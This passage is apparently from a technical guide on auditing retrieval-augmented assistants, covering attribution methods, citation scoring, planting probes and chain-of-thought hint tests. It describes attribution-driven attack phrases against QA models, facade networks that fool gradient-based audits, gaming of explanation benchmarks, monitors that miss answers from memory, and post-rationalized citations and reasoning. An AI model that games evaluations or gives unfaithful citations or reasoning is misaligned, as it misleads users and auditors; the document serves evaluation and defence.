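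### A small example with two passages

Suppose the leave assistant receives two passages. $x_1$ is 1 when the first passage is present and 0 when it is absent, and $x_2$ is defined the same way for the second. The output is 1 when the assistant gives its original answer and 0 when it doesn't.

In one case, either passage is enough, perhaps because the handbook and a summary page both state the number of days. The output is then $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. With both passages present it is 1, and it remains 1 without either one of them, so leaving one out gives each passage a score of 0. For integrated gradients, the baseline is no passages, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $\alpha$ along the line. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, so its score is

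$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

In another case, the answer needs both passages, one giving the entitlement for each pay grade and the other giving the employee's grade. The output is $x_1x_2$, which falls from 1 to 0 when either passage is missing, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is now $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the path, so its integral from 0 to 1 is again 0.5.

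The table adds the case in which the assistant answers from parametric knowledge and needs neither passage.

| | Either passage is enough | Answer needs both | Answer needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from leaving one out | 0 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| Score from integrated gradients | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 each |
| Output with one passage alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with no passages | 0 | 0 | 1 |

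If a system is given two passages and each scores 0 when left out alone, the system may still have used them. To check, the assessor should remove both. If the system no longer gives the same answer, either passage was enough to produce it, and correcting an error in only one may not correct the answer. If the answer stays the same, it came from something other than the passages.

Leave-one-out scores of 1 mean that the answer fails if the retriever misses either passage. They add up to 2 although the output never exceeds 1, so they aren't shares of the credit. The scores of 0.5 from integrated gradients are shares, but they don't show whether the answer would survive the loss of a passage. Shapley values and a plain linear regression on all four combinations of passages have the same limitation here, since both also give 0.5 in the first two cases. An assessor who computes both leave-one-out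 scores and shares can distinguish all three cases in the table. The patterns get harder to interpret with more passages, and testing every pair out of ten takes 45 further runs.

Even methods whose scores add up correctly can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

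Some explanations pick out a small set of words that would be enough for the same output, instead of dividing credit among words. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the two approaches can differ. Its example is a hypothetical program that rates a film review 0.7 if it contains "nice" and, failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both words, Shapley values give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", although the program never checked for "good". The 0.3 reflects what the program would have done with other reviews. Assessors therefore need one kind of explanation to learn what produced an answer and another to learn what might change it.

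### Turning attributions into attacks

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to find words that QA systems relied on too much or too little, then wrote attacks based on those words. They studied one system that answered questions about images, one about tables and one about paragraphs, without retraining any of them.

The image system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. Attribution gave most of the credit for this answer to a few words such as "how" and "bricks", and little to "symmetrical". Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and the system still answered "very". It gave the same answer when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

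Mudrakarta and colleagues used an overstability test to measure this fault over the whole dataset. They ranked words by how often each received the highest score in a question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and measured accuracy as they let more words back in. The image system kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all, and more than half with only the word "color", so "color" itself added much less than half. The top six words were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the system used such words to decide what type of answer to give and then chose among a few answers of that type.

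The table system, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a short program that selects rows and columns. It needed five words to exceed half its normal accuracy, though one of these was an informative marker that the system adds when part of a question matches the table. Given an empty question, the system still produced a default program for each table. On average, 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched this default.

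In a related attack, they replaced the subject of each image question with an unrelated noun that usually got low scores, such as "tweet" or "copyrights". The system gave the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

**Content-free phrases.** Conversely, empty words with high scores can change an answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues put phrases such as "in not a lot of words" before questions about images, and before or after questions about tables. Their controls were equally empty phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the rows for all phrases, a question counts as correct only if the answer stayed correct with every phrase.

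| | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 61.1 | 33.5 |
| One attack phrase | 31.7 to 35.5 | 10.0 to 23.5 |
| All attack phrases | 19 | 3.3 |
| One control phrase | 49.8 to 55.7 | 29.5 to 32.3 |
| All control phrases | 46.9 | 27.1 |

The controls make this the most persuasive part of the study. Any odd phrase did some harm, but phrases chosen using attributions did far more. The figures of 19% and 3.3% come from giving the attacker several attempts at each question, so the rows for a single phrase better indicate the effect of one awkwardly worded question. For questions about tables, the study also used more attack phrases than control phrases, which exaggerates the gap between the combined figures.

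Attributions exposed another shortcut in the table system. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the system chose the operation "first", which picks the top row. Its answer was right only because the table was already sorted by medals. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the system on an existing version of the dataset with altered tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. Dropping words like "at" and "the" from the questions, as people often do when they type a search, reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%.

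They also tested whether attribution scores could predict which of the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang had added to SQuAD paragraphs would fool the model. In 1,000 cases where the model had originally been right, they checked whether the added sentence left out a noun or adjective from the question with a high attribution score. When it did, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% when it didn't. For example, "Australia" scored highly in a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't fool the model, but a version that kept "Australia" did. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of attribution, because a sentence that keeps the important nouns probably also shares more words with the question.

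*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) tested the prefixes on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The attributions came from a different model, so the experiment also tested whether such attacks transfer. The strongest combination of phrases reduced the accuracy of a system called Pythia from 53% to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it scored with no question. The share of questions it labelled unanswerable rose from 58% to 97%. That is safer than inventing an answer, but it leaves a blind user without help. The attack phrases were only slightly more effective than ordinary phrases this time. "Answer this for me", one of the control phrases in the earlier study, reduced accuracy to 46.27%, and the three attack phrases from that study reduced it to between 42.29% and 44.66%.

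All of these systems are far weaker than current language models, but the procedure is still useful. An evaluator computes attributions, looks for important words with low scores and uninformative words with high ones, writes edits that exploit them, and compares how much these edits and control edits hurt performance.

### Checking an attribution method before believing it

A set of scores can look sensible and be wrong, and different methods often disagree about the same answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, proposed two measures that many later studies use. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the model's answer given the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation marks as important:

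$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Removing the words that a good explanation marks should change the answer (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (low sufficiency). The two measures can conflict. In the example where either passage is enough, an explanation that marks only one passage gets the best possible sufficiency, 0, and the worst comprehensiveness, also 0. Where the answer needs both passages, the same explanation scores 1 on both measures, so its comprehensiveness is perfect even though it missed half the evidence. An assessor should therefore report both measures, along with their values for the same number of randomly chosen words.

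Both measures feed the model fragments of text, so they have the same problem as one-word questions. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical criteria because no removal test they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the effects of strange inputs.

A more basic check is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and compute the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they cannot describe anything the model learned, though a large change doesn't prove that they are accurate. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before. The maps looked convincing because they mostly traced edges in the picture. Baniecki and Biecek cite this work in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*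 (2023) as evidence that judging explanations by eye favours whichever methods people find compelling.

**Planting a shortcut** gives the assessor a known correct explanation. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) added artificial words to the training data of text classifiers so that the words determined the label. After confirming that the models had learned the rule, they checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts, and the researchers recommend repeating the test for each new task and model. A RAG system can be tested in a similar way without training. The assessor invents a fact, such as a form number that exists nowhere else, and puts it in one of the ten passages. If the assistant repeats the number, that passage must be its source,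 and a sound method should rank it first.

Camburu and colleagues tested attribution methods on a model in which they knew certain words had no effect. The model rates a beer review by first selecting some of its words and then computing the rating from those words alone. The unselected words can still affect the rating by influencing which words are selected, so the researchers kept only reviews for which the model, given just the selected words, selected the same words again. This discarded 72% of the reviews for one of the three aspects rated.

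LIME's top-ranked word had no effect on the rating in 2.92% to 14.79% of cases, depending on the aspect, and SHAP's in 2.65% to 4.74%. It was more common for the methods to rank at least one irrelevant word above a clearly relevant one, which LIME did in up to 32.08% of reviews and SHAP in up to 16.81%. Some of these errors may come from the difference in aims described earlier, since LIME and SHAP average over altered reviews in which an unselected word might matter. They are still errors for anyone who reads the top-ranked word as the reason for the rating.

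### Do attributions predict what the system will do?

An assessor wants attributions mostly to predict how a system will behave when its input changes. Ye and colleagues tested whether attributions for QA models make this possible. They stated a hypothesis about the model, checked it with realistic edits to the input, and asked whether the attributions for the original question alone could have predicted the result.

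In one example, a model correctly answered "yes" to a question comparing two films that were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", which suggests that the model compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues replaced either or both with "romance", so the explanation was wrong about the model, even though it matched what a careful reader would do.

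They built three sets of tests:

- **Yes-or-no comparisons:** 50 questions, such as whether two astronauts were both from Germany. The edits swap the properties that the model should compare.
- **Two-step questions:** 50 questions that require one fact to find another. The edits add a sentence that answers only the main part of the question.
- **SQuAD with distractors:** 276 questions with misleading sentences from Jia and Liang's collection.

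For each method, they added up the scores of the relevant words and predicted the model's behaviour by checking whether the total was above a threshold. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. "Majority" means always predicting the more common outcome, and "confidence" means using only the model's confidence in its original answer.

| Method | Yes-or-no comparisons | Two-step questions | SQuAD with distractors |
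|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask (learns which words it can hide) | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (interactions between words) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

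Attributions were useful but unreliable. Even the best method was wrong about three times in ten on SQuAD, and two methods did only about as well there as the model's own confidence. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the same examples they used to measure accuracy. On yes-or-no comparisons, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients beat confidence by eight points, which is four questions in a set of 50.

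The AUC allows a clearer comparison because it needs no threshold. It is the chance that a case with one outcome gets a higher score than a case with the other, so guessing gives 50%. On yes-or-no comparisons, the AUC was 49.8% for confidence, 75.2% for integrated gradients and 87.9% for the layer-wise method. The attributions therefore contained information about the model's behaviour that its confidence did not.

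A two-step question asked what government position a certain woman had held. The strongest link ran from "what government position" to "United States Ambassador" in the text, and the part of the question that identified the woman had little weight. When Ye and colleagues added a true sentence saying that Hillary Clinton had been secretary of state, the model changed its answer to secretary of state. A retriever could easily have returned such a sentence.

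They also shuffled the paragraphs, which often changed the model's answer. None of the attribution methods could have shown this, since they score words and not the position of a paragraph. Anyone assessing a RAG system should therefore test separately whether the order of the passages changes the answer.

### Models built to mislead, and measures open to gaming

The checks so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the assessor, but a vendor that submits a model for audit may have a reason to. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed how to make a model's gradients misleading while leaving its answers almost unchanged. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to score every possible answer about equally but to have very large gradients on a chosen word. When they added its output to the original model's,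 the facade dominated the gradients but had almost no effect on the choice of answer. A vendor could interleave the two sets of weights so that inspecting them would not easily reveal the trick.

On SQuAD, the combined model had the same F1 score as the original, 85.2%. The plain gradient ranked the first word of the question highest in 0.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the combined model. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, rose from 0.42% to 62.7%. Integrated gradients stayed at 5.6%, because the method depends only on how the output varies with the input, and the two models' outputs are nearly the same. A facade aimed at common words such as "the" had less effect on question answering. It raised the share of such words left by input reduction only from 24.2% to 28.1%, and it lowered F1 by about two points.

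Integrated gradients can also be fooled. When Wang and colleagues retrained the original film-review classifier to have small gradients before adding the facade, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases, up from 2.2%. LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so this attack doesn't affect them, but other researchers have found ways to fool them. Wang and colleagues advise using several methods that are as different as possible, since it is unclear whether one model could fool them all.

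An attacker can also alter only the input, so that the answer stays the same but the explanation changes. Baniecki and Biecek describe an example in which averaging the explanations from several methods resisted an input designed to fool one of them. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that attackers can also use explanations to convince an expert that a wrong answer is right.

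The measures used to judge explanations can also be gamed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing their predictions or explanations on normal inputs. This was possible because both measures use fragments that look unlike normal text, so a model can respond to the fragments in whatever way raises its scores and behave as before on everything else. If a vendor reports these two scores, an assessor should also ask for results on complete, natural inputs.

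### What the scores cannot determine

Some limits would remain even with an honest vendor and a perfect implementation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, including ordinary neural networks, the paper proves that these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

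When a model has a single input, completeness fixes that input's score as the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Two models that agree at both points get the same score, even if one's output is rising at the actual input and the other's is falling, so the score can't show which way the output would move. The two-passage example has the same structure, since a score of 0.5 fits both a passage that the system could lose without harm and one that it couldn't.

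The proof concerns the worst case, and the scores did better than guessing on the ordinary models that Ye and colleagues used. But the proof shows that good mathematical properties are not enough to trust a method, and that someone has to test it on the particular prediction they care about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether the leave assistant's answer would stay the same without a policy document, the assessor can remove that document and ask again, which is simpler than using any attribution method.

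### Large models and long contexts

Direct queries take a lot of computation when a context contains hundreds of passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation by using removal experiments to learn which of a model's attention heads (the parallel sets of attention weights in each layer) are informative. Averaging the heads is unreliable, but a learned combination performed about as well as methods that rerun the model many times. Once the removal experiments are done, explaining each new answer takes little computation. The method requires access to the model's internal values, so an assessor cannot use it on a commercial assistant behind an API.

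*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides a long context into groups of passages, scores the groups, keeps the most important ones, and splits those into smaller groups until it reaches individual passages. One intended use is to find the text responsible after an attack. If two copies of the same false claim are in different groups and either is enough to produce the answer, a search that scored groups only by leaving them out could discard both. TracLLM can combine scores from several attribution methods, which should reduce this risk.

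Removing a passage to measure its influence can give too low a score when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the leave assistant copies "25 days" from the handbook into its reasoning. If the assessor removes the handbook passage but keeps the written reasoning, the answer's probability will stay close to one, and the passage will score close to zero. To avoid this, the assessor should either include the reasoning in the text whose probability is measured or have the model redo its reasoning after each removal.

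How a model was trained can also affect its attributions. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that training image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs concentrated their gradient scores on fewer pixels and made the resulting saliency maps steadier under random noise. But the maps also became less stable relative to the output, so they could change even when the output barely did. The experiments did not include language models, but they are a reason to repeat the checks on an attribution method after a vendor retrains a system, even if its answers look the same.

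## Checking the citations and the reasoning a system gives for its answer

With input attribution, the assessor computes the explanation. Many systems also write their own explanations, either as citations after each sentence or as reasoning before the answer, and anyone who can see the answer can usually read them. But a language model generates these explanations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so nothing ensures that they describe what the answer depended on.

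Checking a citation means checking both its correctness, which is whether the source supports the sentence, and its faithfulness, which is whether the model used the source to produce the sentence. Suppose the leave assistant answers "25 days" from knowledge stored in its parameters, then cites a handbook page that gives the same number. This is called post-rationalization, and the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the handbook later changes to 27 days, the assistant may still answer 25.

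### Scoring citation correctness

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citation correctness automatically. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and outputs whether the first entails the second. Let $\phi(P, s)$ be 1 if the passages $P$ entail the sentence $s$, and 0 if they don't. The scoring has three steps:

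1. Split the answer into sentences. If the answer is a list, treat each item as a sentence.
2. Give a sentence a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise give it 0. Average over all sentences.
3. Give a citation a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise give it 0. Average over all citations.

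A citation $c$ from the set $C$ attached to a sentence is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations can support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

Low citation recall shows that some sentences are unsupported, and low citation precision shows that some citations are irrelevant. If two sources each support the whole sentence, both count as relevant, because readers may want a second source on topics such as medical advice.

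Suppose the leave assistant writes that full-time staff get 25 days and can carry over five. It cites a handbook page that states both rules and a notice that states only the second. Recall is 1, but the notice counts as irrelevant because it supports only part of the sentence and the handbook page alone supports all of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a real case of the same error and argues for scoring each claim in a sentence separately.

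Recall has a similar problem because it is all or nothing. A sentence with three supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0, the same as a sentence that is entirely made up. Long evidence can also cause errors, since the joined passages may exceed the NLI model's input limit.

Another weakness is that unnecessary citations raise the average. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had five citations, all attached to the word "novel" and the title, but none for "three months", which was the only thing the person had asked about.

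A system can also get an almost perfect citation score by returning the top retrieved passage as its answer and citing it, so an assessor should always report answer accuracy alongside citation scores. In the ALCE experiments, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages gave 40.4% of the expected short answers on a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a citation recall of 73.6%. Without any passages, it gave 38.3% of the expected answers, but citation recall was only 26.7% when the researchers then attached the best-matching passage to each of its sentences. The model dates from 2023, but the comparison still shows that citation quality can differ widely even when answer accuracy is similar.

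### How far to trust an automated judge

Gao and colleagues found that their automatic scores agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether eight automatic scorers showed similar agreement on other material. They used datasets in which people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each generated sentence.

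The table shows how well four of the scorers tell supported sentences from unsupported ones, measured by AUC, where guessing gives 0.50. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in the two texts, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Standard NLI model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
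| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The standard NLI model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. Long answers alone can't explain the drop, because the same model was the best of the eight on HAGRID, which also has long answers. Long evidence may be part of the cause, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words while HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, but letting the model read twice as much text did not help. These results show that a model's good agreement with people on one dataset is a poor guide to its agreement on another. They don't show that ALCE's own scores fail on LFQA, because the NLI model in ALCE was not among the eight.

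Picking the scorer with the best average record didn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues chose the best scorer on three of the first four datasets and applied it to the remaining one. On average, its AUC was 0.172 below that of the best scorer for that dataset. Using MiniCheck on every dataset reduced the gap to 0.044, but no one could have known to choose it without the human labels.

Many assessors now ask a large language model to judge citations instead. Claude Opus 4.8 had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.92 on the same four datasets, with no collapse like the one on LFQA. It cost roughly 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of its responses contained no usable score. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 sentences as supported or unsupported. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 with each other but only about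 0.47 with people. Two models that agree may share the same errors, so adding a second model does not replace human labels.

For the leave assistant, this means having people label a sample of its sentences, comparing several judges on that sample, and reporting the chosen judge's error rate with the citation scores. A later section covers the citation error rates of public products.

Some tools advertised as checking faithfulness actually check correctness. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activations as it answers, measures their distance from a numerical summary of the retrieved passages, and flags the answer if the distance is too large. On one medical dataset with an 8-billion-parameter model, the monitor's AUC was 0.942, against 0.948 for a GPT-4o judge, and it took less than a millisecond, while the judge took about five seconds.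 Yu and colleagues made the unsupported examples for this comparison by replacing the passages with contradictory ones. The monitor therefore measures whether the answer and the passages agree, and an answer the model gave from memory could pass if it happened to match the passages.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model received the cited passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. A system that writes its answer first and then searches for sources fails the third condition by design. If the model receives the passages before it answers, its citations may be faithful, but confirming this requires a test.

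One test follows from the removal and replacement methods covered earlier. If the assessor changes the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or stop citing that passage. Another approach leaves the supporting passage alone and adds irrelevant text elsewhere, which should not move the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues built their planting probe on this second idea. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere developed for RAG, with five retrieved passages for each question:

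1. Ask a question from Natural Questions, and record the answer and its citations.
2. Take a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to another passage.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the context.
4. Find the same statement in the new answer, and check whether the model now cites the altered passage.

The words "Emperor penguin" added to the end of a passage about something else don't support any claim, so a model that cites the passage has probably just matched the words. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the passage was random.

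### Adding a control

A raw rate like 57% doesn't show how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the probe with a control that leaves the words out, and subtracted one rate from the other:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage with the words}) - P(\text{cites the passage without them})$$

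Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of another passage. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

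The table gives the results on Natural Questions. The "same sentence" is the sentence in the new answer that best matches the one the words came from.

| Passage that received the words | What counts | With the words | Without them | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but uncited | The same sentence cites it | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| From a different question | The same sentence cites it | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
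| Already cited for another sentence | Any sentence cites it | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| Already cited for another sentence | The same sentence cites it | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

The third row shows why a control matters. Khan and Bhuyan deliberately chose passages that the original answer already cited somewhere, so the rate without planted words was 100%. The raw rates for this variant ran from 79% to 90% across four datasets, which alone would suggest widespread post-rationalization, but subtracting the control rate gives a negative effect on every dataset.

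That negative result doesn't show that the model is free of the problem, as the fourth row shows. When the researchers looked only at the sentence whose words they had planted, they found an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points across the datasets in the same cases. The raw rates were high because the researchers had counted citations anywhere in the answer, and subtracting the control could not correct for that. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% also comes from passages that the model had already cited, and it has no control, so it is probably the least reliable of their three results.

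The 0 of 371 in the first row follows from the experiment's design. Removing the four words restores the original context exactly, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. The model therefore repeated its original answer, and the researchers had selected only cases where that answer did not cite the passage. A commercial assistant's answers vary, so an assessor would have to measure how often it cites the passage without the four words.

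Neither study tested how often appending four unrelated words changes a citation. The 14% may therefore include some changes that any small edit would have caused, whether or not the added words matched.

### What the rates mean

Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia, but they measured how often four planted words moved the citation, which happened for about one sentence in seven. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful may differ. In the Joker case, the original answer may well have come from the article about Ledger, which would make the first citation faithful and only the second one wrong. The probe can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for the passage with the best support would keep citing the article and pass.

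Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. The planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might be following its instructions. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It doesn't fit the Joker case well, since an unfinished phrase in a cartoon summary is much weaker support than an article that states the fact.

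The rate also varied with the material, from 14.8% on HAGRID, 14.0% on Natural Questions and 9.1% on QAMPARI to only 2.9% on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the wider web. An assessor should therefore run the probe on the system's own documents. The probe requires control over the passages but not access to the model's weights.

It would be a mistake to read 57% and 14% as evidence that citations have become more faithful, or that small models cite more honestly than large ones. Besides using different models, the studies counted differently:

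- **Cases included.** Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which was 63–70% of them. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If the remaining cases all counted as failures to cite the altered passage, 57% would become roughly 36–40%.
- **Citations allowed.** Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, so the altered passage could join the original source. Qwen had to choose one.
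- **Words planted.** Wallat and colleagues planted the exact words that Command R+ had marked as cited, often a name. Khan and Bhuyan chose four words by counting characters.

A result from a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show how larger models behave. A larger model may be better at detecting that a cartoon summary doesn't support a claim about a film. But it also has more parametric knowledge, which gives it more opportunity to answer from memory and find a source afterwards. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to run the same probe, with the same scoring, on models of several sizes.

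### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it in this way. They gave all four models the same five passages and planted words in passages the model had not cited. The table shows the percentage of sentences whose citation moved.

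| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

Of the twelve differences from the original model, only R-Search's 3.0-point drop on RAGTruth was statistically reliable. Khan and Bhuyan point out that none of the rewards depended on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence, so citing the wrong passage did not lower the agents' rewards.

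The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, that is half the original model's rate of misplaced citations, so training could have removed a third of them without the study detecting it. The agents normally run their own searches over several turns, but the researchers prevented this to keep the evidence the same. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two models' rates cover somewhat different questions. Given these results, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a large improvement when the passages are fixed, but the study did not test what happens when an agent chooses its own sources.

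### Looking inside the model

The planting probe shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not how the model's internal computation leads to one. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined that computation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a sentence about something else.

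They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other at a chosen place and measures what changes. After the answer, the model could either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Let $d$ be the strength of its preference for the bracket over the full stop. The score of a patch from the run with the relevant document into the other run is

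$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that they had no effect.

Whether the model cited depended on many components. An early layer appeared to mark that "Uganda" occurred in both the document and the question. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break citing. Later layers combined this signal with others. Disrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of the citing, while restoring one component typically recovered only 10–30%.

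Van Dort and Heuss also found that they could make the model cite more or less with little effect on its answers. Multiplying the output of the relevant components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. They conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that citing may run alongside the process that produces the answer instead of following from it.

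This is a plausible mechanism for results like the Joker case, but it doesn't directly confirm that explanation. Van Dort and Heuss mostly studied whether the model cites a single document, while the planting probe tests which of several passages it cites. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't establish that answering and citing are separate processes. Some of the late effects on citing also appeared at the answer's own words, which suggests the two are at least partly connected. When they applied the same adjustment to questions with several documents, the share of responses that cited exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is too low to show much about ordinary RAG systems.

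That finding suggests a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The assessor can give the leave assistant a document that mentions annual leave repeatedly but never gives the number of days. If the assistant answers "25 days" and cites that document, it probably chose the citation because the phrase "annual leave" matched.

### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but some models justified medical answers with details of images they had never received. The hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer:

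1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Add a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share that does is the faithfulness rate.

As when leaving out passages, the assessor should repeat the unaltered question several times, here to estimate how many of the switches happen by chance.

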